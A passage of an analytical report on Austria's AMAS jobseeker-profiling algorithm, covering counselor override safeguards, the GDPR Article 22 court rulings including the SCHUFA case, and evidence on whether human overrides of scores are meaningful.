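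The classification then influenced what the counselor offered. Someone in the low group had to attend an information day at an outside support organisation, but could refuse everything after that. Anyone who refused would see the AMS counselor at least once every four months. Unemployment benefit did not depend on the group. PPC Land reports that the low group would have kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, so an override mattered most to people who wanted one of the expensive training programmes.

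### The safeguards

The AMS relied on more than the BAM field to give counselors the final say in practice. The list below draws on AMS documents and PPC Land's account of the judgment.

| Safeguard | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Training and written guidelines | Taught counselors the model's error rate, what it left out and when to depart from it |
| Explanatory text | Showed which features stood out in a jobseeker's record |
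| AMAS contact in each office | Checked the plausibility of a classification that a counselor doubted |
| Block on overwriting | Stopped the computer from undoing a counselor's change |
| Monitoring of changes | Allowed managers to step in if a counselor routinely accepted the computed group |
| Perspective check | Re-examined a jobseeker before a move to the low group took effect |
| Ombudspersons | Mediated in disputes and had a second person in the office look at the case |

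The block on overwriting was essential because the computer recalculated jobseekers' chances every month. Without it, counselors might have had to repeat each override every time, and many would probably have given up.

In Austria, monitoring was supposed to draw attention to counselors who never changed the computer's result, which was the opposite of the green warning's purpose in the Polish software. This could have protected counselors who disagreed with the computer if managers had used the records this way, but there is no published example of a manager doing so.

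About 30 per cent of jobseekers had no explanatory text, because the software generated one only for people with complete records. This excluded people with gaps in their employment history, some of whom had a particularly high risk of a low rating, so counselors had less information in the cases where they most needed an explanation.

The texts were also easy to misread. Marte-Huainigg warns that the features named in them were conspicuous but had not caused the classification. In the script, however, the counselor tells the jobseeker that the two most important features had the strongest effect on the result. A counselor who followed the script might have looked for an error in the wrong place. She could have asked the AMAS contact for help, since staff could look up an individual case and its inputs in the AMS's data warehouse.

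Training for counselors came late. In April 2019 the AMS had an internal platform with information and discussion forums, and was preparing workshops and an interactive exercise. It also told the Ombud that its counselors had a solid basic knowledge of statistics. *AMS Algorithm on trial* (Allhutter, Fischer and Mager, 2020) called for specific training in February 2020. The next month epicenter.works (2020) asked the AMS how it trained counselors and whether training materials existed yet. Marte-Huainigg's slides from that month show training scheduled until the end of June, more than a year and a half after the pilot began.

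The guidelines for overriding the model were a better idea. The AMS told the Ombud that the guidelines covered the model's known weaknesses and included "soft" criteria meant to draw on counselors' experience. PPC Land reports that the training named motivation, housing, debt and details of a person's qualifications. A counselor who knew the model had no information on debt could give a jobseeker's debt as a reason for an override, without having to claim that she could do the statistics better.

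PPC Land reports that each office had an ombudsperson, but the AMS told the Ombud that they were in each provincial organisation and that every office displayed their contact details. The ombudspersons could persuade an office to look at a case again, which was more than Polish jobseekers had. They could not give jobseekers a right to the final say, because it belonged to the counselor.

### Whose results counted

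The AMS's performance targets made the promise less convincing. The 2020 targets counted the effectiveness of training only for the medium group. The AMS left out the low group when measuring the success of its programmes and the length of unemployment. Marte-Huainigg notes that only the computed values counted for these purposes for the time being.

Suppose the computer puts a woman in the low group, and her counselor moves her to medium and spends money on a course for her. If she then finds work, the office gets no credit towards its training target, because she is still in the low group in the statistics. The office's figures also don't suffer if the course fails.

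This rule made sense because, if the counselor-set value had counted, an office could have improved its figures by moving its most difficult clients to the low group. The AMS had to choose between targets that offices could manipulate and targets that didn't reflect counselors' judgment. It chose the second, at least for 2020, so managers who watched their figures had reason to care more about the computer's groups than the counselor's.

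This is still not evidence of pressure on counselors. The targets carried no penalty for an override, and an office could even take a chance on someone with a low computed score without harming its success rate. But the targets also gave counselors no reason to look for people whose computed scores were too low.

### The critics' case

The most thorough criticism came from a study by the Institute of Technology Assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, with the Technical University of Vienna. The Upper Austrian Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, commissioned it. The study ran from August 2019 to October 2020, according to EPTA's *AMS algorithm*, an entry in a European database of technology assessments, so the pilot was under way for most of that time.

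The AMS introduced the IC value as an extra aid to counseling, but the Austrian Academy of Sciences concludes in its project summary that it would have far-reaching consequences for jobseekers, AMS staff and the organisation. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, an earlier article from the same research group, offers a reason, arguing that everyday use gives an algorithmic system influence of its own.

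The AMS called the computed group a "second opinion," but a counselor could see it before she had formed her own, and the easiest thing to do was to leave it in place. If she did that often enough, she might start to think of the computed group as the default and her own assessment as the exception.

Lack of time would make this more likely. Campaigners against the system claimed that AMS interviews usually lasted only 15 minutes and that counselors would be under enormous pressure to justify contradicting the computer. Fifteen minutes is about three times as long as the average Polish profiling interview, but the AMS wanted counselors to use the time to discuss a jobseeker's chances, explain the calculation, ask for the jobseeker's own view, plan the next steps and find suitable jobs.

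The AMS had a partial answer to this. It planned to send people in the low group to outside organisations, partly to free up time for everyone else. If that had worked, counselors would have had longer to talk to people in the medium group. But they might not have used the extra time to question classifications, since the AMS also wanted them to place people in jobs faster.

Some of the criticism went beyond the evidence. Presseclub Concordia (2022), a Vienna press club, claimed in an event notice that the algorithm degraded AMS staff to mere administrators. By then the AMS had long since stopped the project, and counselors had never had to use the algorithm. The claim is a forecast of what compulsory use would have done, and it leaves out counselors' power to change a jobseeker's group.

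Bachberger-Strolz criticises the AMS for leaving counselors and jobseekers out of the system's development, yet she expected very little to change in practice because the rules on target groups for programmes were to stay the same. She also quotes a United States labour official who said in 2018, after about 25 years of profiling, that the greatest difficulty was winning over front-line staff, who did not want the system to determine whom they served or how. Evidently, not all American counselors had come to rely on the score, so it could shift from a second opinion to the default, but this was not certain.

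Better safeguards might have reduced that risk. The Academy recommended rights of access and objection for jobseekers, and new skills for counselors. Mager and Allhutter (2021) again called for transparency and a right to appeal in *How fair is the AMS Algorithm?* These proposals were partly a response to bias in the system, which a counselor's override could not solve. Vitt's (2020) summary of the study, *Socio-Technical Analysis of the so-called AMS-Algorithm*, reports that the system discriminated against groups far from the labour market and that its developers had used hardly any procedures to avoid bias. A counselor could correct the group assigned to one older jobseeker, but she could not see from a single record whether the model underrated older people in general.

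The Academy's researchers worked from internal and public AMS documents and from studies of similar systems abroad. The AMS itself described the missing explanations, the late training and the targets based on computed values. The researchers predicted that counselors would stop questioning the computer, which was reasonable given the Polish experience but was not based on observing AMS counselors at work.

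### What is known from the pilot

The AMS does not appear to have published an override rate for the pilot. There is also no published count of upward and downward changes, and no survey of counselors' views of the system. The AMS could have calculated a rate by counting the records in which the two values differed, since it stored them separately and monitored changes.

The closest thing to a figure comes from the AMS's comparison of a trial version of the model with estimates by counselors who knew the circumstances of the cases. The two agreed in three out of four cases. Where they differed, the counselors tended to be slightly more pessimistic. The AMS did not report the number of cases or say whether the counselors had seen the computed result first.

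Agreement in 75 per cent of cases is less impressive than it sounds, because most jobseekers belonged in the same group anyway. Suppose that counselors and the computer each rated 32 per cent of people high, 64 per cent medium and 4 per cent low, as the model did at the start of cases with complete records. If they assigned these ratings independently of each other, they would still agree in

0.32² + 0.64² + 0.04² = 0.51,

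or 51 per cent of cases. The test may have used a different mix of people, which would change this figure. But the counselors probably did agree with the computer more often than chance would explain, while still having a different opinion about a substantial minority.

In the Austrian test, counselors disagreed with about one in four of the computer's classifications. Polish counselors changed fewer than one in a hundred. But the Austrian figure measures disagreement rather than overrides, because counselors in the test only had to give an opinion. In an interview, they would have had to enter the change and explain it to the jobseeker.

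The counselors' pessimism also complicates the case for human control. This comparison suggests that counselors would have moved more people down than up, whereas public debate concentrated on jobseekers whom the computer might rate too low and a counselor might move up. The counselors may have been right, because they knew things that the model left out, or they may have had their own prejudices about who could find work. The AMS evidently took the second possibility seriously, since it gave their pessimism as its reason for requiring a perspective check before a downward change.

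In its August 2019 reply to epicenter.works, the AMS claimed that the computer and the counselor together would certainly give the best results. The comparison could not show that, because it measured whether the two agreed, not which of them was right when they disagreed.

Even a published override rate from the pilot would have been hard to interpret. In April 2019 the AMS wrote that it had so far only analysed and categorised people, and had not treated anyone differently because of the model. Since a classification had few consequences, counselors had little reason to change it or to fear changing it. PPC Land describes the pilot as voluntary, so those who chose to use the system may also have been more interested in it than their colleagues.

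Only compulsory use would have properly tested the AMS's promise and the critics' prediction. The new guidelines on support and funding were due to take effect on 1 July 2020, and compulsory use was to start six months later. Counselors who disagreed with the computer would then have had to do so during a normal working day, with a jobseeker's course depending on the decision. The data protection authority's ban stopped compulsory use from starting.

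Independent research might have filled part of the gap. In its leaflet, the ministry had promised that a recognised institute would start observing the system in practice in 2019 and report regularly. In March 2020 the AMS was still preparing this research, and later that year Bachberger-Strolz called the lack of accompanying social research one of the project's serious mistakes. The AMS did have evaluations of the perspective check and the outside support service, but it cited no override figures from either.

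It is probably too late to calculate a rate, since the AMS deleted its AMAS data in the autumn of 2020. PPC Land reports that the voluntary pilot continued until the legal position was clear, which is hard to reconcile with the deletion. The AMS could have compared the two stored values with later employment records to check whether the counselor's or the computer's assessment was right when they disagreed. Seven months of records would have been enough for the short-term forecast, but the forecast that determined the low group needed 24 months, and the authority banned the system after 21.

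## When a score counts as the decision: the Austrian court cases

EU law in principle forbids decisions about people that rest only on automated processing. The AMS argued that counselors, not AMAS, made the decisions. Between August 2020 and September 2025, the data protection authority and two Austrian courts issued four rulings on that argument. They disagreed about whether it was enough that counselors had the formal power to decide, or whether it also mattered how strongly the score guided them.

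### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies only if three conditions all hold:

1. Somebody or something takes a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

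The GDPR does not define "decision". Its introductory recitals give two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful even if the person never objects, unless it is necessary for a contract, has the person's explicit consent, or is authorised by EU or national law. Such a law must contain safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health, which was one of the inputs to AMAS.

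Nobody claimed that jobseekers had consented to AMAS or that it was necessary for a contract, so if Article 22 applied, the AMS needed a law that authorised automated decisions. If a counselor's involvement kept AMAS outside Article 22, the AMS needed only a legal basis for processing the data.

### The ban of August 2020

The authority opened a review on its own initiative on 10 March 2020, according to PPC Land. The AMS supplied detailed documentation on 11 August, and the authority issued its ban on 16 August, although press reports give the date as 19 August. The ban barred the AMS from using AMAS to process jobseekers' data from 1 January 2021 unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. Parliament did not create one in the intervening four and a half months.

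Austria's Higher Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), later summarised the authority's two grounds. One was the lack of a sufficiently specific law. The employment service act set out the tasks and goals of the AMS but did not mention profiling. The authority argued that profiling produced "informational added value", meaning that the AMS learned something about a person from the score that it did not learn from the separate entries, and that the law had to refer to this expressly.

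The other ground was Article 22. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to counselors, but objected that the guidelines did not bind the AMS, so nobody could review whether the AMS had complied. It also thought that counselors might base some decisions on the score alone.

The objection to the guidelines mattered in practice because a jobseeker had no rule to enforce in court if a counselor simply accepted the computed group. The concern that counselors would rely on the score was a prediction, because compulsory use had not begun.

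### December 2020: the final say settles the matter

On 18 December 2020, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions taken without any human intervention, not profiling that supports a human decision. Counselors used AMAS as a source of information and had the final say, so Article 22 did not apply.

The court also disagreed with the authority about the guidelines. Under the employment service act, they bound every part of the AMS, including the counselors. Both sides may have been right, since a guideline can bind staff without giving jobseekers a right to enforce it.

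The authority had argued that counselors would routinely adopt the computed value because consultations had become shorter. The court did not examine whether this was likely. It treated routine acceptance as a matter of the AMS's duty to prevent improper use of the data processing, which was separate from the lawfulness of the processing and not part of the case. The judges added that the authority itself had accepted that the AMS's internal precautions were adequate.

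This distinction has some logic, since a tool can be lawful even if some people misuse it, and a court reviewing a ban on a future rollout had no misuse to examine. But the court treated routine acceptance as a breach of the rules by individual counselors. Polish counselors who accepted a profile after a four-minute interview broke no rule and did what the software and their working conditions made easiest. By the court's reasoning, Polish profiling would not have been automated decision-making either.

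The court permitted an appeal because Austria's highest courts had not yet ruled on how the relevant GDPR articles applied to profiling, and the authority appealed.

### SCHUFA: a credit score as a decision

The Higher Administrative Court waited for the EU Court of Justice to decide a German case, C-634/21, which it did on 7 December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sends this score to banks, which decide whether to lend. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked whether SCHUFA's calculation could itself be an automated decision. That court had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

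The Court of Justice found that all three conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a probability. The calculation was profiling, so it was automated. The score also affected the applicant significantly, because the bank's action depended on it "maßgeblich" (decisively), in the German wording. The court concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if it decisively influences whether somebody else makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person.

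The judges were concerned that a narrower reading would let companies avoid Article 22. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's score would fall outside the rules even though it had practically determined the outcome. Applicants would also have had trouble finding out why they were refused. SCHUFA would not have had to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank generally could not, because it lacked the information.

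Before this ruling, an organisation could argue that the second condition was not met because an employee approved every result. The Court of Justice ruled that the decision is made earlier, when the score is calculated, and no human takes part in that step. The employee's approval alone is therefore no longer enough to settle the question, but what the employee does with the score still matters because it is evidence of how strongly the score guides the outcome.

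The ruling did not set a percentage above which influence becomes decisive. Refusal in almost all cases was enough, but a court could still struggle to classify a system whose users followed the score three times out of four. Agreement with a score also doesn't prove that the score influenced the decision, since a bank that examined every application thoroughly might reject the same people that SCHUFA rated poorly.

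Germany's Federal Court of Justice later made this easier for rejected applicants to prove. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, an article on the German site Netzpolitik, explains that if a refusal follows soon after SCHUFA transmits a score, the court presumes that the score caused it, so applicants no longer need the bank's internal records. The same judgments limited the right to a detailed explanation of the calculation to people who had suffered a concrete disadvantage. They came after the last AMAS judgment and do not bind Austrian courts, but they show how much can depend on who has to prove decisive influence.

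### December 2023: the final say is not enough

On 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Higher Administrative Court overturned the Federal Administrative Court's judgment. It held that calculating the IC value would itself be an automated decision if the value decisively determined a jobseeker's customer group and so had legal or similarly significant effects.

The score could still count as the decision even though a counselor had the final say. In the SCHUFA case, the bank also made the final decision on the loan. The separation between the calculation and the later decision might be purely formal, in which case it could not take the calculation outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

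Suppose that the engineer from the AMS training slides, whom the computer put in the medium group, meets his counselor, and she leaves the group unchanged and books a course. Under the 2020 judgment, a human had made the decision, and no further inquiry was needed. Under the 2023 judgment, a court would also have to ask why she kept him in that group. She might have weighed his skills and contacts and reached the same result as the computer, or she might have confirmed the medium group because it was already on the screen.

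The lower court had found that instructions and training would stop counselors from accepting results without question. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof replied that this might show counselors did not rely exclusively on AMAS, but that it did not rule out AMAS being decisive. For example, a counselor can listen to a jobseeker describe his debts and still let the score determine his group.

The Higher Administrative Court could not decide the point itself because the lower court had not established how counselors were to use AMAS, including which other factors they took into account and to what extent. The higher court therefore sent the case back without approving AMAS or finding it unlawful, and ordered an oral hearing in which both sides could add facts.

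| Condition | SCHUFA's credit score | AMAS, as the case stood in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | Yes, if the lender's action is decisively led by the score | Yes, if the IC value decisively determined the customer group; facts missing |
| Solely automated | Yes, the calculation was profiling | The calculation was undoubtedly profiling |
| Legal or similarly significant effect | Yes, a poor score nearly always led to refusal | Not settled |

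In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection when a decision involves three parties (the agency, the bank and the applicant). In Austria, the AMS both calculated the score and decided on the help, so it could explain the calculation to the jobseeker. This difference weakens the comparison with SCHUFA, but the Higher Administrative Court applied the test without discussing it. The court's conclusion still seems right, because a score can influence staff in the same organisation as easily as it can influence a bank. If the test applied only between separate organisations, an authority could avoid it by doing its own scoring.

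### Whether AMAS needed its own statute

The Higher Administrative Court rejected the authority's other ground. Austrian data protection law requires a specific statutory basis when a public authority interferes with a person's data, but the court applied this requirement only to the exercise of sovereign powers. The AMS exercises such powers when it decides on unemployment benefit. When it advises jobseekers and draws up their support plans, it provides a service, and the law treats it much like a private body.

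The authority had argued that the two activities could not be separated, because job placement is closely tied to unemployment insurance. The judges answered that the AMS had no power to compel jobseekers in its advisory work and that jobseekers had no legal claim to the programmes in their plans. A support plan also could not by itself lead to a benefit sanction.

AMAS therefore had to meet only the general requirements of the GDPR. According to the court, a law must describe the public task clearly but need not describe every use of data that serves the task. The employment service act described the tasks of the AMS and listed the data it could process. Jobseekers could foresee that the AMS would use those data to assess their chances, since it needed such an assessment to help them find work.

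Processing health data required a substantial public interest, and the court held that getting people into work and using public money efficiently met that test. It noted that the AMS processed only health data relevant to a person's ability to work. The authority had also objected that profiling was a special kind of processing, but the court held that the GDPR addresses the special risks of profiling in Article 22, not in the general rules on processing.

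Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had demanded more in 2018, when it required a statute that dealt with profiling itself. The rulings differed partly because the Austrian act already listed the data, while the Polish act left the list to a minister, and partly because the courts applied different standards. The Polish judges applied constitutional limits on collecting personal information, whereas the Austrian court held that its stricter national rule did not cover advisory work. But the courts also disagreed about scoring, since the Austrian judges did not think the general rules required parliament to mention it.

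In both countries, jobseekers had weaker protection because they had no right to a particular kind of help. The Polish Tribunal gave this as one reason they did not need a separate appeal against a profile. In Austria, the lack of such a right helped place counseling outside the stricter data protection rule. This legal distinction may have mattered little to the people affected, since they lost the same training place whether or not they had a legal claim to it.

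The Austrian court was stricter about Article 22. If the score was the decision, the general act would not be enough, because it plainly contained no provision authorising automated decisions. The authorisation did not necessarily have to be an act of parliament, but it had to be clear, precise and foreseeable, and include safeguards against errors and discrimination. The lower court had not checked whether such an authorisation existed. Whether Austria needed new law would therefore also depend on the answer to the question about counselors.

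### September 2025: the counselor's part is substantive

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again annulled the ban (case W256 2235360-1, available in Austria's public legal database). BayLfD's *Privacy in Bavaria* (2025), a newsletter from the Bavarian data protection commissioner, lists the judgment as a ruling on how Article 22(1) relates to the general rules on lawful processing and how the article applies to a mathematical model of labour-market chances. PPC Land has the fullest press account, which quotes the judgment in translation and gives its length as 30 pages.

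According to that account, the judges accepted the SCHUFA test but found that AMAS did not have decisive influence. A personal interview always came before the counselor's assessment, for which she was responsible. She was "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the computed value in each case, so her involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". The court also relied on the AMS's safeguards, including training and monitoring.

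The authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without using their discretion. The judges replied that the AMS had taken sufficient measures to prevent and correct this, and they saw "no indications" that counselors would still treat AMAS as decisive.

These findings answer only part of what the Higher Administrative Court had asked. They identify other factors that counselors were supposed to consider and describe the procedure, but they do not establish to what extent counselors took those factors into account, which the higher court had also asked. That would have required evidence from actual cases, such as how often counselors changed a jobseeker's group after learning about a debt, because instructions can show only how much weight the factors were supposed to have.

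PPC Land mentions no override rate, review of case files or observation of interviews. By its account, the judges based their findings on rules, training and control mechanisms, not on observed behaviour. They may have had evidence that the press did not report, such as witness testimony at the hearing. But they could hardly have had a full analysis of the pilot, because the AMS had deleted its AMAS data five years earlier.

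Even the finding about monitoring concerns what managers were supposed to do. If they had used the records during the pilot to identify counselors who never changed the computer's result, what they found would be much better evidence than the existence of the monitoring mechanism. Poland also had interviews, training and a formal power to change the result, but these did not lead to many overrides.

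In the court's defence, it had to judge a system that had never been in compulsory use, and figures from the pilot would have been of little help. If public bodies had to prove how their staff would use a tool before introducing it, they could never introduce one. It is also reasonable to presume that trained staff will follow binding instructions until there is evidence that they do not.

But the absence of indications meant little, because nobody had published data that could have provided them. The Court of Justice noted in SCHUFA that an organisation processing personal data must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles. Applied strictly, this duty would have required the AMS to show that its controls worked. The GDPR gave the authority several kinds of corrective order, so instead of issuing a ban it could perhaps have asked for such evidence, for instance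 override figures from a limited period of compulsory use.

The judgment also leaves some objections to AMAS open. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025), published before the ruling, treats the case as one about transparency and procedural fairness as well as data protection. A finding that counselors decided for themselves does not show that the model treated women and older people fairly, or that jobseekers could effectively challenge a classification.

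### What became of AMAS and Article 22

The Federal Administrative Court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but according to Eurofound, the authority (the Datenschutzbehörde) could still ask the Higher Administrative Court to hear an extraordinary one. It brought such an appeal in a 2025 case about a fine for video surveillance and won on one of its two points. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), does not list a Higher Administrative Court ruling in the AMAS case. That is only weak evidence that the authority accepted the judgment, because a ruling on an appeal filed in the autumn might have come after the end of the year. Press reports described the annulment as final.

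An appeal would have changed little in practice, because the AMS had already deleted everything in 2020. Its head, Johannes Kopf, explained that the ban also covered the storage of data. He put the loss at around €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT. When Eurofound writes that the judgment supports the "continued use" of AMAS, this can only mean that the court would allow a system of this kind, provided that counselors kept a substantive role.

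The deletion came before the AMS won its first court case that December. At the time, a notice on Netzpolitik's *Schlagwort* page about automated decisions suggested that the AMS could use the system nationwide from spring 2021. According to Kopf, the AMS would have had to rebuild the system first.

After the 2025 judgment, Kopf said the AMS had been certified as having acted lawfully and criticised the public for prejudging the case. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* also quotes his reasons for not reviving AMAS: too much time had passed, and today one would probably use AI instead of regression calculations. The AMS was continuing its own research and exchanging ideas with employment services in other European countries. An AI-based successor would face the same legal test, since Article 22 depends on how much the result influences the decision,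 whatever method produced it.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus Regulation, which would amend the GDPR, including Article 22, and several other laws. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) did not list the Article 22 changes among the main amendments in its newsletter. It expected the Council and the European Parliament to negotiate for at least two to three years because the proposal went well beyond technical adjustments. The package was still pending when the authority published its annual report in March 2026. On the authority's timetable, the EU would not adopt it before late 2027, so the version of Article 22 that the courts applied to AMAS is presumably still in force.

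## How to tell whether a power to override is real

Poland's override rate of 0.58 per cent could mean that nearly all the computed profiles were right, or that counselors approved whatever the computer produced. Supporting either conclusion requires facts about the score, the counselors and the help on offer.

### Two arguments from one number

The argument that the tool is usually right has three premises:

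1. Counselors changed very few profiles.
2. Counselors usually noticed when a profile was wrong.
3. Counselors who noticed a wrong profile usually overrode it.

A low override rate shows that few profiles were wrong only if counselors notice errors and override the profiles they find wrong. To notice an error, a counselor needs time and some knowledge of the jobseeker beyond the answers on the form, and Polish interviews averaged about five minutes. A counselor who does notice an error may still leave the profile unchanged if an override is risky, if it would not lead to better help, or if there is an easier way to get the same result. Each of these was true for at least some Polish counselors.

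The argument that the counselor is a rubber stamp starts from the same number:

1. Counselors changed very few profiles.
2. Many profiles were wrong.
3. Counselors did not correct the wrong profiles in some other way.

These premises imply that counselors left many errors in place. The second premise requires an independent measurement of how often the score was wrong, and nobody has published one for Poland. The third is doubtful because some counselors chose answers to get the profile they wanted.

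Even if all three premises are true, the counselor may not be a rubber stamp. She might study each case and make the same mistakes as the questionnaire, for example because she believes that people who register for health insurance don't want to work. A critic would also have to show that she would have accepted a different profile just as readily.

Some official guidance comes close to the rubber-stamp argument. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Several warn that authorities should treat decisions as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. Frequent agreement is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to show that oversight has failed, because a careful counselor with an accurate tool would also agree with it often.

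Defenders of scoring can point to comparisons in which algorithms predicted long-term unemployment better than counselors did. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), which includes a case study of German employment offices, cites two sources for this. One is the OECD comparison by Desiere and colleagues, whose Swiss and Swedish examples gave more mixed results. These comparisons concern statistical models, not a points system like Poland's.

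Both arguments also depend on what counts as a wrong profile. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, distinguishes between giving programme places to the jobseekers at highest risk of unemployment and giving them to those who would benefit most. If the aim is to maximize benefit, even a perfect forecast of risk can lead a counselor to send the wrong person on a course, so a counselor who overrides an accurate forecast may be making a better decision.

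### How many errors overrides could have corrected

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 profiles are wrong and that counselors change 0.58 per cent of all profiles, or 5.8 on average. Even if every change corrects an error, an average of 94.2 errors remain. Overrides can therefore correct at most 5.8 per cent of the errors, which is the override rate divided by the error rate.

| Wrong profiles per 1,000 (assumed) | Largest share that overrides could correct |
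|---|---|
| 5.8 or fewer | All |
| 10 | 58% |
| 50 | 11.6% |
| 100 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 2.9% |

If Polish counselors corrected most errors through overrides, then fewer than 12 profiles in 1,000 were wrong. That error rate would be remarkably low for a questionnaire in which one hesitant answer could add eight points.

The calculation covers only errors that remain after the counselor has entered the answers. If she picks an answer in order to get the right profile, she prevents an error before the computer can make it, and it appears in neither number. The calculation also assumes that every override is right. To allow for mistaken overrides, let e be the share of profiles that are wrong, c the share of wrong profiles that counselors change, and f the share of correct profiles that they change. Then

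override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

The ministry knew only the left side of this equation. Three imaginary offices show how different the right side can be:

| Office | Wrong profiles (e) | Wrong profiles changed (c) | Correct profiles changed (f) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, alert counselors | 1% | 58% | 0% | 0.58% |
| Poor tool, passive counselors | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0.58% |
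| Changes unrelated to errors | 10% | 0.58% | 0.58% | 0.58% |

The ministry's statistics would look the same for all three offices. To tell them apart, the ministry would have had to review a sample of cases independently and estimate c and f. Counselors exercise useful judgment when c is much larger than f, whatever the override rate is.

### Three counselors who are hard to classify

A counselor may read every file, talk to each jobseeker for half an hour and still agree with the computer 99 per cent of the time. Her power to override is real if she would have changed the profiles she accepted had they been wrong. Her office could test this by giving her 200 fictional files, 20 of them with wrong profiles. If she changes 18 of the 20 and hardly any of the rest, she probably agrees with the tool so often because it is usually right. A colleague who clicks through the files without reading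 them would miss most of the errors, even though the two might have the same override rate in their daily work. People may be more careful in an exercise than on a busy afternoon, however, so a good result would show that she can catch errors but not how reliably she does so on the job.

Another counselor adjusts a jobseeker's answers until the computer produces the profile she wants. Her override rate is zero, but she determines more outcomes than most of her colleagues. Her influence is real, but it doesn't come from her formal power to override, which may still be nominal. This matters to the jobseeker because a false answer stays on file.

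The ministry could have looked for such cases in its own data. If many counselors had adjusted answers to keep people out of profile III, there might have been unusually many totals of 57 to 59 and unusually few of 60 to 62. The pattern would have been weak before the points became public, when counselors had to guess what each answer was worth. Even a clear pattern would not have proved that counselors were responsible, since jobseekers could prepare their answers too.

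The last counselor changes 20 per cent of profiles at random. If 100 of her 1,000 profiles are wrong, she changes about 20 wrong ones and 180 correct ones. Even if all 20 wrong profiles end up in the right group, 260 profiles are now wrong instead of 100. She would pass a test that required a minimum number of overrides, and her power to override is real, but it leaves jobseekers worse off.

### The Swiss trial

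Measuring how much a score influences counselors requires knowing what they would have decided without it. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, measured this in a Swiss trial that ran from May or June to December 2005. The government planned the trial for 21 employment offices. Within the offices, the researchers randomly gave 146 counselors access to a statistical tool and left 137 without it. Counselors who had said beforehand that they did not want to take part were in neither group.

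The tool predicted how many months of stable employment a jobseeker would have in the 12 months after starting each type of programme. For one jobseeker, the forecast was 6.7 months with no programme for now, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course. The screen marked the statistically best options in green and the worst in red. Counselors could open the predictions online and had full discretion over what to do with them.

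The researchers also calculated predictions for the control group's clients without showing them to anyone. They could then compare how often each group of counselors chose what the tool recommended. Without Geneva, where counselors almost completely ignored the tool, the results were as follows:

| Counselor's choice within 90 days | With access | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the top recommendation | 12% | 12% |
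| Was among the best options | 29% | 29% |

Access to the tool made no measurable difference. Counselors with access looked at the predictions for only 37 per cent of their clients, and 15 per cent of these counselors never looked at any. The effect could have been concentrated among the clients whose predictions they did open, so the researchers estimated it separately:

effect of opening = (agreement with access − agreement without access) / share of clients whose predictions counselors opened.

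If access had raised agreement by 3.7 percentage points, for example, opening a prediction would have raised it by about 10 points. The actual estimates were close to zero and almost all statistically insignificant. Behncke and colleagues ruled out that counselors were already making the recommended choices, because the control group's choices differed greatly from the recommendations. They suggest that counselors trusted their own experience more, or feared that a successful tool would later limit their discretion.

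Disagreement alone does not show meaningful oversight. Counselors with access departed from the top recommendation in 88 per cent of cases, but they had not looked at the recommendation for almost two thirds of their clients.

Polish and Swiss counselors both had the final say, but the Polish ones almost always accepted the computer's result and the Swiss ones ignored it. The most obvious difference is that the Polish profile stood by default and changing it required a written reason, while the Swiss recommendation had no effect unless the counselor opened it and acted on it. The tools also had different purposes, since the Polish one assigned jobseekers to a group and the Swiss one recommended a programme, so the comparison cannot show that the default alone explains why the counselors acted differently.

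A few Polish offices could have run a similar comparison by having counselors record their own choice before the software displayed the profile. A score's influence is the rate at which counselors agree with it when they can see it, minus the rate when they cannot. Polish counselors left the profile unchanged in 99.42 per cent of cases. If they would have chosen the same profile in 99 per cent of cases without the software, it had almost no influence. If they would have done so in 75 per cent, the figure from the AMS's own comparison of counselors and model, its influence was about 24 percentage points. A similar test in Austria would have given the courts evidence on whether the IC value had decisive influence.

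A related question is whether the counselor or the model is right when they disagree. Data like those from *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (Arni 2026), a field experiment registered with the American Economic Association, could help researchers answer it. The project collects behavioural data through a tool in the unemployment insurance database that also provides the predictions, and links these data to people's later earnings and employment.

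### Do people follow scores too readily?

The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice.

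These percentages are shares of the whole sample, so they do not show how likely people were to accept wrong advice. The 9 per cent is 143 cases out of 1,592, including people who received correct advice. If a quarter of the sample had received wrong advice, 36 per cent of those people would have followed it. Likewise, the rate at which people rejected correct advice cannot be calculated without knowing how many received it.

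People may also follow advice selectively. In two experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no automation bias, and participants treated advice from an algorithm much like advice from a human expert. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

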